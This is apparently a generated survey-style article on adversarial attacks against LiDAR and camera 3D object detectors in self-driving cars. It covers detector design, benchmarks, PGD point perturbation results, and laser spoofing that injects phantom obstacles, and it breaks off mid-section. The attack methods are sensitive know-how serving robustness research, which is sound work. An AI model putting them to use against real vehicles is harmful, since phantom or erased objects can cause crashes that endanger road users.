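# Adversarial attacks on 3D object detection in autonomous driving, and why defences from image classification transfer poorly

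## How a 3D detector works, and what image-classifier defences assume

A self-driving car locates the objects around it with a 3D detector, a neural network that takes in data from cameras, LiDAR (a laser scanner that measures distance by timing reflected pulses) or both. For each object it detects, the network outputs a labelled 3D box with a position, size, heading and confidence score. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, describes driving software as a chain of perception, planning and control. Each stage relies on the output of the one before it, so a wrong box can lead to sudden braking or a collision.

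An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a network's input that produces a wrong output. An attacker usually wants a 3D detector either to put no box around a real road user or to put a box where the road is empty. Battista Biggio and others demonstrated the first gradient-based attacks on machine-learning models in 2012 and 2013, and from 2014 Christian Szegedy and others showed that deep neural networks were vulnerable too. Much of the later work concerned image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole picture, and the main defences come from that work. They transfer poorly to 3D detectors, largely because the two kinds of network differ in their inputs, their outputs and how people judge whether an output is correct.

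### From a laser sweep to a list of boxes

A LiDAR on the roof of a car sends out laser pulses as it spins, and each reflection gives one point with three spatial coordinates and a reflectance value. The points from one full turn, or sweep, form a point cloud. *Vision meets Robotics*, by Geiger, Lenz and colleagues, describes a 64-beam scanner that turned ten times a second and had a range of 120 m. A sweep held about 120,000 points on average, but the number varied because a pulse leaves no point if it meets nothing within range or passes through a transparent surface.

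Standard image networks depend on the fixed grid of pixels in a photograph, but point clouds have no such grid. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (Kim and Kaur, 2024) describes them as irregular, unordered and sparse. Most detectors therefore start by sorting the points into a grid of voxels, which are small cells of space, or pillars, which are vertical columns above a square of ground.

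*PointPillars* (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018) divides the ground into squares 16 cm on a side, each the base of a vertical pillar. Around 97% of the pillars are empty, which leaves 6,000 to 9,000 with points in them. The detector describes each point by nine numbers: its coordinates, its reflectance, and its offsets from the average position of the pillar's points and from the pillar's centre. It stores these in a table with room for 12,000 pillars of 100 points each. If a pillar holds more than 100 points, the detector picks 100 at random, and if it holds fewer, zeros fill the gap.

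A small network then computes 64 features for every point and keeps only the largest value of each feature in the pillar. Taking the maximum makes the order of the points irrelevant, but it also lets a single point set a feature for the whole pillar. The program writes the 64 values back to the pillar's position on the ground, producing a bird's-eye view (BEV), a top-down grid of features that an ordinary 2D image network can process.

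The network does not draw boxes from nothing. It starts from anchors, which are boxes of a standard size placed at regular positions across the grid. For cars, Lang and colleagues used an anchor 3.9 m long, 1.6 m wide and 1.5 m high, in two orientations. With their grid settings this comes to roughly 110,000 candidate boxes per sweep. For each candidate the network outputs a class score and seven corrections: three for position, three for size and one for heading. Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its output is:

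L = (1/N) (2 · L_loc + 1 · L_cls + 0.2 · L_dir)

Here N is the number of anchors that match a real object. L_loc measures errors in the box's geometry, L_cls measures errors in its class, and L_dir measures confusion between its front and back. An attacker can try to raise the loss through any of the three terms.

Many neighbouring candidates will describe the same car. The detector removes the duplicates by non-maximum suppression, which keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats with the boxes that remain. A score threshold then discards weak candidates. This procedure gives an object some protection against being hidden, which a classifier's label lacks. If an attack lowers the score of the best box for a car, the detector keeps the next-best box instead. To make the car vanish, the attacker has to push every good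 candidate for it below the threshold.

VoxelNet, an earlier network, divides space vertically as well as horizontally, into cells rather than pillars, and processes the cells with 3D convolutions, which are slower. It still groups points, extracts features, proposes candidates and cleans them up in much the same order.

### Starting from cameras

Each pixel in a camera image records the direction to an object but not its distance, so a small car nearby and a large one further off can fill the same pixels. Song, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, therefore call depth estimation from a single image an ill-posed problem. Networks compensate with what they learned in training about the usual shapes of objects, the geometry of street scenes and the continuity of motion between frames.

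A car with several cameras can combine their views. The detector extracts features from each image and, as Khan and colleagues describe, projects them onto a 2D ground plane. The result is again a bird's-eye view, and the later steps resemble those of a LiDAR detector. If the estimated depth is wrong, the projection puts a car's features in the wrong part of the grid, and the predicted box is misplaced too.

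A fusion detector uses both camera and LiDAR data. It can combine them early, by projecting LiDAR points into the camera image before computing any features, or late, by running two detectors and pairing boxes that overlap. Some networks merge the two sets of features between these stages, and Lang and colleagues mention MV3D and AVOD as examples.

### The three datasets

Nearly all measurements of 3D detector attacks and defences use three public driving datasets. The oldest is KITTI, which Geiger and colleagues recorded in and around Karlsruhe, Germany, in daytime on five days in autumn 2011. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) contains 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, including night and rain. The Waymo Open Dataset, introduced in *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019), has 1,150 scenes of the same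 length from San Francisco, Phoenix and Mountain View.

| | KITTI | nuScenes | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiDARs and cameras | 1 and 4 | 1 and 6, plus 5 radars | 5 and 5 |
| LiDAR sweeps per second | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Average points per frame | 120,000 | 34,000 | 177,000 |
| How a box counts as correct | overlap with the true box | distance between centres | overlap with the true box |

Human annotators drew the true boxes. In the Waymo data, each box has seven parameters: three for the centre, three for length, width and height, and one for the heading. The boxes are upright, so they don't record any tilt of the object.

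### When is a box correct?

Unlike a classifier's answer, which is either right or wrong, a detector's box is always somewhat off, so scoring it requires a threshold for acceptable error. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the volume that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the volume they cover together. It runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for a perfect fit. For their baseline results, Sun and colleagues required an IoU of 0.7 for vehicles and 0.5 for pedestrians. KITTI's 2D benchmark, *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*, uses the same thresholds for cars and pedestrians. The companion 3D benchmark, listed in *Object Detection Evaluation*, has 7,481 training and 7,518 test point clouds and scores the overlap of 3D boxes.

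These thresholds are stricter than they sound. Take a true box 4 m long and a predicted box of identical size, shifted 1 m along its length. They share 3 m of length and together cover 5 m. Width and height cancel out, and the IoU is 3/5 = 0.6. Under the 0.7 rule the detector has missed the car, although it gave the label "car" and put the box mostly in the right place. For a shift of s metres the formula is

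IoU = (4 − s) / (4 + s),

which stays at or above 0.7 only while s is at most 1.2/1.7, or about 0.71 m. Sideways there is even less room: for a car 1.6 m wide the limit is about 0.28 m. Small errors also multiply. A box that is off by a tenth of its length, a tenth of its width and a tenth of its height has an IoU of only 0.57.

For nuScenes, Caesar and colleagues match boxes by the distance between their centres on the ground plane, with thresholds of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. They chose this over IoU because pedestrians and bicycles take up so little ground that a slight offset can bring the overlap to zero, and because camera-only detectors tend to make large position errors. The choice of measure affects comparisons between attacks. If an attack pushes the box of that 1.6 m wide car 0.4 m to the side, the IoU drops to 0.6 and the car counts as missed on Waymo, but the box still matches at all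 four nuScenes thresholds.

From the matches comes the accuracy score. Precision is the share of reported boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that some box matches. A lower score threshold lets more boxes through, which tends to raise recall and reduce precision. Average precision (AP) condenses the trade-off into one number, the area under the curve of precision against recall. In Waymo's version,

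AP = 100 ∫ max{p(r′) : r′ ≥ r} dr, for r from 0 to 1,

where p(r′) is the precision at recall r′. Mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over the object classes, and on nuScenes over the four distances as well. Even without an attacker, position costs a detector dearly. When Sun and colleagues ran PointPillars on the easier Waymo vehicles, it reached an AP of 80.1 for outlines seen from above, but 63.3 once height and vertical position counted too. Beyond 50 m the 3D figure was 35.7.

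Studies of attacks often report the mAP ratio, which is the score under attack divided by the clean score. If mAP falls from 60 to 15, the ratio is 0.25. Because mAP gives no extra weight to the objects that matter most to the driver, an attack that erases one pedestrian ahead may hardly change it. Other studies report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts in which the intended false or missing detection occurs. Neither metric alone is enough to determine whether a car would have crashed. For example, a box displaced by 1 m can count as a miss in the benchmark but still make the vehicle brake.

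### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial example is an altered input x + δ that the model gets wrong, even though it gives the correct answer y for the original input x. In the classical setting, the attacker's change δ must be small enough that y remains the correct answer. To ensure this, the attacker may use any δ whose norm, a measure of its size, is at most some limit ε.

The literature mostly uses two norms. The l2 norm is the length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number. Limits on these norms allow different kinds of change. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with values scaled from 0 to 1, an l-infinity limit of 8/255 lets an attacker alter all 150,528 values, each by an amount that is hard to see. Using the full allowance everywhere gives an l2 length of about 12. Turning one black pixel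 white gives an l2 length of only 1.7, but exceeds the l-infinity limit more than thirtyfold.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to look for a harmful δ. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows how each input number would have to change to make the model more wrong. The attacker takes a small step in that direction, moves any change that went past the limit back inside it, and repeats. For the l-infinity norm one step is

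x ← Π[x + α · sign(∇L)],

where α is the step size and Π stands for the return to the permitted region. The number of steps can range from a handful to hundreds.

Computing this gradient requires the model's parameters, and an attack that uses them is called a white-box attack. A black-box attacker doesn't have the parameters, but can query the model many times and observe its outputs, or build the adversarial example on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target. Few attackers would have the parameters of a commercial car's detector, but researchers use white-box attacks to study the worst case.

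An adaptive attack is designed to take the defence into account. Defences need to be tested against adaptive attacks because a defence that stops examples computed against the undefended model may still fail when an attacker computes new ones against the defended model.

### Three defences built for classifiers

Input transformations alter the image before the classifier receives it. The defender compresses the image as a JPEG, blurs it, reduces the number of colour levels or resizes it at random. This is meant to destroy the finely tuned detail of an adversarial pattern while leaving the pictured object recognisable. The method takes little compute and leaves the classifier unchanged. It also removes some genuine detail, but a classifier can usually tolerate the loss because many different pictures lead to the same label. An adaptive attacker responds by including the transformation in the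 attack, using a smooth approximation if the transformation has no usable gradient.

Adversarial training changes the model itself. At every training step the defender runs an attack, usually PGD, on the current model and trains it to give the right answer on the results. Formally, the defender looks for parameters θ that minimise the average of

max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), over all δ with norm at most ε,

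where f_θ is the model. The correct label y stays fixed while the input changes. The resulting robustness is tied to the kind and size of change used in training; a model hardened against faint noise over the whole image may still fail on a bright sticker. The method is also expensive. With ten PGD steps, each training step needs about eleven passes through the network where ordinary training needs one.

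In certified robustness, the defender computes a radius r for a given image and proves that the label stays the same for every perturbation δ with norm at most r, whatever method the attacker uses. Randomised smoothing, which runs the classifier on many noisy copies of the image and takes a vote, is one way to obtain such a radius for a large network. The proof does not cover changes beyond the radius, or changes that the norm describes badly.

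### Four assumptions and the matching facts

Image-classifier defences usually assume that the input has a fixed size, the attacker makes small changes bounded by a norm, the output is one label, and there is time for extra computation. Defences differ in how much they rely on each assumption.

Defences from image classification assume an input of fixed size. They treat an attack as x + δ, where δ contains a change for every number in the input x. This works for images, but point clouds vary in size from sweep to sweep. If an attacker makes a LiDAR record 60 extra points, or lose 60, the change can't be written as x + δ. To measure it, the defender first has to decide which points in the two clouds correspond, and the usual norms don't include a rule for this. PointPillars converts each cloud into a table of fixed size, but the table still differs from an image because a point that moves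 a millimetre across a boundary enters a different pillar. This jump also disturbs the gradients an attacker or defender would compute.

Defences from image classification assume that an attacker makes only small changes, bounded by a norm. For a LiDAR point, a small change might mean one no larger than the sensor's own error, about 2 cm for the scanners behind KITTI and nuScenes. An attacker who puts an object on the road or fires a laser at the sensor can reach only one part of the scene, but can change that part by metres. Few points have to change. According to Caesar and colleagues, an object 80 m away contains at most about 100 LiDAR points, which is 0.3% of an average nuScenes sweep, and Waymo's harder category includes objects with five points or fewer. An l-infinity limit of 2 cm excludes these attacks. A limit of several metres would include them, but it would also let every other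 point in the scene move that far, and no detector could work under those conditions. Image classifiers have a version of this problem, since a conspicuous sticker on a stop sign greatly changes some of the pixels, but in driving such large, local changes are the ordinary case.

Image-classifier defences assume that the model outputs one label. A classifier withstands an untargeted attack as long as the right label keeps the highest score. A detector has to get about 100,000 candidate boxes right, each with its own score and seven continuous numbers. An attacker can create a phantom car by raising one candidate's score above the threshold at a suitable spot. An attacker can also move a real car's box without changing its label, as in the 4 m example, so a guarantee that the label "car" will hold doesn't guarantee that the box is in the right place. Defences carried over from classification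 therefore need a new definition of success that covers missing, extra and misplaced boxes, and there is more than one reasonable way to write it.

Image-classifier defences can assume there is time to spare, because a program that sorts photographs can spend a second on each. KITTI's and Waymo's scanners deliver a new sweep every 0.1 seconds, and the one used for nuScenes every 0.05. Lang and colleagues ran PointPillars at 62 sweeps a second, fast enough for six passes in 0.1 seconds. VoxelNet takes 225 milliseconds per sweep, too long for even one. Many entries on KITTI's leaderboard list run times between 0.04 and 0.1 seconds, though on differing hardware. A defence that needs a thousand noisy copies, run one after another through PointPillars, would take 16 seconds per sweep, and a car at 50 km/h covers more than 200 m in that time. Parallel hardware would reduce the delay but cost more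 and use more power.

Adversarial training adds nothing to a detector's running time, because the extra computation happens during training. That computation is growing as models get larger. *STELLAR* (2026) describes 3D detectors with up to 500 million parameters and a training set of more than 50 million driving examples. With ten PGD steps per example, one run through that set would take about 550 million passes through the network.

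## Attacks that alter LiDAR points in software

An attacker with access to a car's data can edit a point cloud after the LiDAR has recorded it and before the detector receives it, by moving, deleting or adding points. *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) calls these perception-level attacks, because they change the detector's digital input and nothing on the road. Lasers aimed at the sensor can also add and remove points, but with less control over each one. Researchers can therefore use software attacks to measure how badly a detector can fail when the attacker can change its input almost freely.

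Zhang, Hou and Yuan (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, tested all three attacks on eight detectors, using KITTI and Waymo data. They adapted the attacks from point-cloud classification, where a network classifies a single scanned object.

### Moving, deleting and adding points

To move points, the attacker gives every point p_i in the cloud X its own displacement δ_i, no longer than a limit ε, which produces an altered cloud X_a. If G is the set of true boxes, the attacker looks for the displacements that minimise

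J = −L_det(X_a, G) + λ · D(X, X_a).

L_det is the detector's loss, D measures how far the altered cloud is from the original, and λ sets the weight of that distance. Because of the minus sign, a low J means a high loss. One step of the search is

X_a ← Clip[X_a − α · ∇J / ‖∇J‖].

Clip applies the limit ε to each point separately. Zhang and colleagues tried a single large step, 40 small steps with momentum (each step keeps some of the previous steps' direction), and 40 steps of PGD from a random start. They set ε between 0.5 and 10 cm.

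To delete points, the attacker scores each one by the length of its gradient,

s_i = ‖∂L_det / ∂p_i‖,

and removes those with the highest scores. The removal takes ten rounds, with new scores after each, because the remaining points matter more once their neighbours have gone. Strictly, s_i measures how much the loss would change if the point moved slightly, which is only a stand-in for what happens when the point disappears. It still finds points that matter. You, Xuo and Demetriou (2026), in *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack*, combined importance maps from many scenes and found that detectors take most of their evidence from a small part of the space.

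To add points, the attacker copies the highest-scoring ones and moves only the copies, again by gradient steps and within a limit ε. An added point has no counterpart in the original cloud, so the attacker needs a distance that works without pairs. Zhang and colleagues used the Chamfer distance:

D_C = average over p in X of min ‖p − p′‖ + average over p′ in X_a of min ‖p′ − p‖,

where each minimum runs over the points of the other cloud. It matches every point with its nearest neighbour, which is one possible answer to the problem of deciding which points correspond.

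These formulas don't require the result to be physically possible. A moved point can leave the path of the laser pulse that recorded it, and an added point can sit behind a solid surface. Zhang and colleagues argue that the attacks are plausible because range errors displace real points, dark surfaces and fog remove them, and pulses from other cars' LiDARs add them. But the attacks are optimised to find the most damaging displacement, which weather and sensor noise would produce only by chance.

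### Results on KITTI

The eight detectors differ mainly in how they represent the point cloud. Four use voxels, PointPillars uses pillars, 3DSSD and PointRCNN use the raw points, and PV-RCNN combines voxels with points. All eight detect cars, pedestrians and cyclists. The table gives the clean mAP and the mAP ratio under each attack, both in percent. The added points could move up to 30 cm from where they started.

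| Detector | Reads | Clean mAP | Points moved up to 10 cm | 2% of points deleted | 164 points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | voxels | 69.64 | 70.80 | 67.92 | 85.50 |
| Voxel-RCNN | voxels | 74.36 | 80.24 | 64.84 | 91.45 |
| PDV | voxels | 75.91 | 61.61 | 48.13 | 64.14 |
| Part-A² | voxels | 74.85 | 75.11 | 64.54 | 92.58 |
| PointPillars | pillars | 67.22 | 7.28 | 65.14 | 89.80 |
| PV-RCNN | voxels and points | 71.03 | 49.80 | 63.21 | 90.56 |
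| 3DSSD | points | 71.48 | 19.07 | 57.75 | 68.27 |
| PointRCNN | points | 72.62 | 14.44 | 68.49 | 72.86 |
| Average | | 72.14 | 47.29 | 62.50 | 81.89 |

Moving points did the most damage on average. With movement limited to 10 cm, it cut the mAP of PointPillars from 67.22 to 4.90, which is 7.28% of its clean score (one sentence in the paper misprints this as 72.82%). But 10 cm is about five times the scanner's own error, and the attack is much weaker at realistic sizes. With a limit of 1 cm, PointPillars keeps 81% of its clean score and PointRCNN 90%, while five of the other six detectors keep at least 96%.

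Deleting 2% of the points from a full KITTI sweep of 120,000 removes 2,400. A distant object may contain fewer than 100 points, so the attacker could erase more than 20 such objects completely. PDV is the detector most affected by both deleted and added points. Zhang and colleagues suspect the cause is a module that counts the points inside each candidate box and uses the count to adjust the confidence score.

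An independent rerun produced similar figures for moved points. In *LiDAR-SHIELD*, Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues (2026) ran PGD with the same 10 cm limit and measured ratios on KITTI of 65.48% for SECOND and 10.59% for PointPillars. On scenes from the driving simulator CARLA, the ratios were 73.21% and 3.46%.

### Why voxels disturb the attack

Zhang and colleagues found that voxels interfere with the attack itself, so the table may overstate how well voxels protect a detector against moved points.

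Most voxel detectors begin by describing each occupied voxel by the average of its points:

f_V = (1/N_V) Σ p_i,

where N_V is the number of points in voxel V. If one of the points moves, the average moves by 1/N_V of that distance, whichever point it was. The gradient is therefore identical for all of them:

∂L/∂p_i = (1/N_V) · ∂L/∂f_V.

A gradient step moves every point in a voxel in the same direction by the same amount, so the attacker can't use it to spread the points out or move one of them separately.

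Moving a point can also put it in a different voxel, an effect the gradient does not capture. Suppose a voxel covers the stretch from 0 to 5 cm and contains points at 1, 2 and 4.5 cm, which average 2.5 cm. According to the gradient, a higher average would raise the loss, so the attacker moves each point 1 cm to the right, to 2, 3 and 5.5 cm. The average would rise to 3.5 cm if all three points stayed in the voxel, but the point at 5.5 cm now belongs to the next one, and the remaining two still average 2.5 cm. If the next voxel was empty, it is now occupied, which affects the boxes SECOND predicts because it uses the locations of occupied voxels as well as their contents.

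Zhang and colleagues tested three versions of the PGD attack on SECOND, whose voxels measure 5 by 5 by 10 cm. The figures are mAP ratios in percent.

| Version of the attack | Limit 5 cm | Limit 7 cm | Limit 10 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points keep their old voxels | 99.35 | 99.20 | 98.63 |
| Points go into new voxels | 101.78 | 103.19 | 93.77 |
| Points go into new voxels, every step reversed | 91.95 | 85.74 | 70.80 |

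The attack had almost no effect when the moved points stayed assigned to their original voxels. When the points were reassigned to voxels after the move, as they would be in a real detector, the attack slightly raised SECOND's accuracy in one setting, to 103.19% of its original value. The attack worked after the sign of the step was reversed, so that each point moved in the direction that should have lowered the loss.

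Zhang and colleagues found this by trial and give no derivation, but the effect depends on voxel size. With voxels of 20 by 20 by 40 cm, which a point is less likely to leave, the ordinary attack lowered the ratio to 89.55% and the reversed one raised it to 101.78%. The gradient becomes more reliable as fewer points cross a voxel boundary. They kept the reversed step for their other experiments on voxel detectors with standard settings, so SECOND's 70.80% in the main results already includes this correction.

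Flipping a sign is a crude fix, and other researchers have corrected the gradient itself. *End-to-End Pseudo-LiDAR for Image-Based 3D Object Detection* (2020) replaces the all-or-nothing assignment of points to voxels with a soft one, in which a point also influences neighbouring voxels. For their attack in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* (2020), Tu and others similarly included a version of the detector PIXOR in which a voxel's value rises gradually as a point approaches its centre, because this made gradients easier to compute. *Dynamics-aware Adversarial Attack of 3D Sparse Convolution Network* (2021) and *Dynamics-aware Adversarial Attack of Adaptive Neural Networks* (2022) go further and include the voxels that a point might enter at the next step. *Adaptive LiDAR Scanning* (2025) uses a simpler workaround, giving each point the gradient of the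 voxel with the nearest centre. The ratios for SECOND and the other voxel detectors don't come from attacks of this kind, and a better gradient might well lower them.

### How a weak attack makes a detector look safe

The result of an attack is only an upper limit on robustness, because a better search may find a more damaging change. PGD follows the gradient to find harmful changes. If the gradient is misleading, PGD returns a weak adversarial example that the detector withstands, even though a harmful change of the same size exists. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described this problem for image classifiers in 2018 and called it obfuscated gradients.

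One way to check for it is to compute the perturbation on a different model, with gradients that voxels do not disturb. Zhang and colleagues used PointNet++, a network trained for semantic segmentation (labelling every point with a class such as road or car). They ran PGD on that network, again with a limit of 10 cm, and gave the altered point clouds to the detectors. SECOND's ratio fell to 48.09%, compared with 70.80% when the attack used SECOND's own parameters. Part-A²'s ratio fell from 75.11% to 47.43%, and Voxel-RCNN's from 80.24% to 59.95%. With momentum instead of PGD, SECOND's ratio fell to 41.92%.

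This is the opposite of what would be expected, because a white-box attacker knows everything about SECOND and could have chosen the same displacements, which were within the limit, but the search missed them. Perturbations computed on five of the seven other detectors also hurt SECOND more than its own did, and those from PointRCNN cut it to 49.77%. PointPillars shows the normal pattern. Its own gradients bring it down to 7.28%, while perturbations from any other detector leave it above 80%.

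There are smaller signs of failed searches too. PDV scored 61.61% under 40 steps of PGD but 59.35% under a single step, although more steps should give a stronger attack. When Zhang and colleagues added points to KITTI sweeps, SECOND's mAP was 53.59 with a limit of 0.5 m and 60.40 with a limit of 1 m. The larger limit allows every displacement that the smaller one does, so the true worst-case mAP cannot be higher under it. The 103.19% is also evidence of a failed search, because leaving the points unchanged would have given 100%.

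A fairer estimate uses each detector's lowest ratio across all the attacks in the study that moved points by up to 10 cm. This reduces the average from 47.29% to about 33%. The four voxel detectors and PV-RCNN then have ratios of 38% to 49%, while PointPillars, 3DSSD and PointRCNN stay between 7% and 19%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that voxel detectors are still generally more robust than those that read raw points. These ratios support that conclusion for the attacks tried so far, but the gap is much narrower than in the white-box results.

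### What makes PointPillars so weak

PointPillars also sorts points into cells, but it does much worse than SECOND. Three differences might explain the gap: its cells are tall columns, it has no 3D convolutions, and it represents points differently. Pillar width was evidently not the cause, because when Zhang and colleagues varied it from 8 to 20 cm, the ratio under a 10 cm attack never rose above 8%.

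How each point was described made a large difference. The researchers removed one or both of the offsets that PointPillars includes alongside each point's coordinates and reflectance, then attacked the resulting networks with PGD. The figures are again mAP ratios in percent.

| What describes each point | Limit 5 cm | Limit 10 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates and reflectance only | 83.77 | 64.25 |
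| With offset from the average position | 49.65 | 25.24 |
| With offset from the pillar's centre | 36.50 | 11.59 |
| With both offsets | 32.86 | 7.28 |

Without the offsets, PointPillars is nearly as robust as SECOND appeared to be under its own white-box attack, even though it still has tall pillars and no 3D convolutions. Zhang and colleagues therefore attribute the vulnerability to the encoding. They don't explain the mechanism, but scale is probably part of it. Coordinates span tens of metres, so a shift of a few centimetres hardly changes them. The offset from the centre of a 16 cm pillar ranges only from −8 to +8 cm along each side, so the same shift can take it from one end of that range to the other.

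The 64.25%, like SECOND's 70.80%, comes from a white-box attack. Removing the offsets may have made the network more robust, or it may partly have made the gradients less useful to the attacker. The test with perturbations from a segmentation model doesn't help distinguish these explanations, because it covered only the standard PointPillars.

### A newer study with nearly the opposite ranking

Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, tested two older detectors, PointPillars and CenterPoint, and two newer ones, PillarNeSt and FocalFormer3D. They report the drop in average precision for cars as a percentage of the clean score, so a higher number is worse for the detector.

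| Detector | Reads | Points moved, nuScenes | Points moved, Waymo | Points added, nuScenes | Points deleted, nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | voxels | 65.5 | 91.0 | 3.9 | 15.1 |
| FocalFormer3D | voxels | 38.9 | 88.5 | 7.8 | 20.6 |
| PillarNeSt | pillars | 20.2 | 18.6 | 32.2 | 24.6 |
| PointPillars | pillars | 10.0 | 9.4 | 85.4 | 25.9 |

They conclude that pillar detectors resist moved points but are weak against added ones, and that voxel detectors have trouble with moved points. PointPillars is the strongest of the four detectors here, although it was the weakest of the eight in the earlier study when points moved.

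PointPillars on Waymo is the one combination that both studies tested, and its clean mAP was almost the same in each, at 57.0 and 58.4. Under PGD with a 10 cm limit, Zhang and colleagues saw it fall to 2.8, a drop of 95%. The newer study's 9.4% refers to cars alone, but this can't account for the difference. If the average over three classes is 2.8, the score for cars is at most 8.5. That leaves the attacks themselves as the main suspect. Zhang and colleagues raise the detector's entire loss. The attack that Chandorkar and colleagues chose lowers a confidence score,

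confidence = √(P_class × IoU_score),

where P_class is the predicted probability of the class and IoU_score is the predicted quality of the box.

The measurements are consistent if each result is treated as an upper limit on robustness. PointPillars cannot be robust to moved points in general, because PGD found displacements of up to 10 cm that ruin its performance, and the failure of another attack doesn't change that. The large losses of CenterPoint and FocalFormer3D make it harder to believe that voxels offer much protection. The conclusions about which design is safer do conflict, and the newer study has a weakness on this question. Chandorkar and colleagues deliberately chose attacks so that each detector would face at least one they expected it to handle badly. They expected added points to hurt pillar detectors and moved points to hurt voxel detectors, and those are the patterns they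 found.

Other studies disagree that pillar models are more vulnerable to added points. In the KITTI results above, PointPillars kept 89.80% of its score, and SECOND, a voxel model, kept 85.50%. When Gkillas and colleagues added 300 points, with the same 30 cm limit, the gap widened, with PointPillars keeping 87.85% and SECOND 71.73%. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial robustness analysis of LiDAR-included models in autonomous driving*, placed points above a vehicle to hide it and found voxel models easier to deceive. The case for a general weakness of pillars depends largely on the 85.4% loss of PointPillars on cars. For pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, it lost 36.5%, not much more than FocalFormer3D's 31.8%.

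Chandorkar and colleagues also report that detectors without anchors have poor robustness. But CenterPoint and PillarNeSt have the same kind of anchor-free output stage. Moving points on nuScenes reduced detection performance by 65.5% for one and 20.2% for the other, a difference that the lack of anchors can't explain.

Their claim that the detectors are robust to black-box attacks is also too broad. It is based on LiDAttack, which queries the detector repeatedly and improves its points by trial and error. The attack typically reduced the four detectors' performance by less than 2.6%. But when Gkillas and colleagues ran a version that placed 20 points near each target and allowed up to 1,000 queries, SECOND's mAP fell from 70.43 to 52.51, a loss of about a quarter. Perturbations computed on a segmentation model are also black-box attacks, and they reduced SECOND's performance even more.

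The newer study is more useful on the kinds of error that attacks cause, which mAP does not show. Most of the errors were missed objects rather than phantom ones. For objects that were still detected on nuScenes, the attacks degraded heading more than position or size, and a planner needs the heading to predict where a car will go. The study also measured success per object, excluding objects that the detector had already missed on clean data. An attack succeeded if the label became wrong or the confidence fell below 0.15. By this measure, moving points succeeded in about 70% of cases, averaged over the detectors, and worked about as well on objects within 20 m of the car as on distant ones.

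### Does a denser point cloud help?

Zhang and colleagues inferred that denser data makes detectors more robust. When points moved by up to 10 cm, PDV kept 61.61% of its score on KITTI and 84.37% on Waymo, which has about 50% more points per frame. Four other detectors also did better on Waymo, but the three weakest did slightly worse, with PointPillars at 4.9%, PointRCNN at 12.1% and 3DSSD at 16.3%. More training data could also explain the improvement, since the Waymo training set has 158,361 frames and the KITTI training set has 3,712.

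Chandorkar and colleagues compared results on nuScenes and Waymo, which has about five times as many points per frame, and concluded that point density and robustness are largely unrelated. Moving points harmed both voxel detectors more on Waymo than on nuScenes, but harmed both pillar detectors about equally on the two datasets. The datasets also differ in ways other than density, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of density.

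When they grouped objects by the number of points on them, they found that for most pairings of detector and attack, the detector was more robust on denser objects, as Zhang and colleagues would expect. Exceptions included CenterPoint and FocalFormer3D, which failed under moved points at every density. Isolating the effect of density would require thinning the sweeps of a single dataset, retraining the detectors on them and repeating the attacks, which neither group did.

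## Attacks on LiDAR in the physical world

An attacker who cannot reach a car's software can still influence what its LiDAR records. Laser light aimed at the sensor can create points where there is no surface (point injection) or make the sensor lose the points of a real object (point removal). An attacker can also mislead the detector by placing a specially shaped object in the sensor's view. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) surveys 19 physical attacks on LiDAR perception and sorts them into spoofing, reflective objects and adversarial objects.

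An attacker using a laser can add fewer points, and place them less precisely, than one who can edit the data directly. The attacker also has to keep the laser aimed at a small sensor on the roof of a moving vehicle. These limits were severe in 2019 but have loosened a great deal since.

### The first phantom vehicles

Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, tried to make Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, report an obstacle about 5 m ahead of the car. In the laboratory, they could reliably inject 60 points into a 16-beam LiDAR across 8° of its horizontal view. They first injected simple shapes such as a wall, but Apollo reported none of them as obstacles.

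They then used Apollo's parameters to search for better positions for the injected points. The program shifted, rotated and scaled recorded sets of these points to raise the scores Apollo uses to classify parts of its grid as belonging to an obstacle. With 60 points, this white-box attack succeeded in about 75% of cases. The researchers tested it by digitally adding the points to 300 sweeps from a 30-second drive in Sunnyvale, California. Points computed for one sweep usually still worked over the following 1.5 seconds, so the car did not have to be exactly where the attacker expected.

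Apollo's processing made the attack easier. In one case, the software grouped 20 injected points with reflections from the ground and detected an obstacle of 283 points. Apollo loses some height information when it converts the point cloud into a 2D grid, which makes obstacles harder to separate from the road surface.

In Apollo's simulator, the phantom made a car travelling at 43 km/h plan a stop within one second and kept another car waiting at a traffic light that had turned green. Because the simulator replays recorded sensor data and models the car as following its plan exactly, these tests show the car's decisions but not their physical consequences.

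### Why 60 points can pass for a car

A real car 5 to 8 m ahead returns about 2,000 points and fills about 15° of the view. In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) asked why a detector would accept a fake car with far fewer points and a narrower angle. They noted that real cars can also return few points when they are partly hidden or far away, and a detector has to recognise these cars too.

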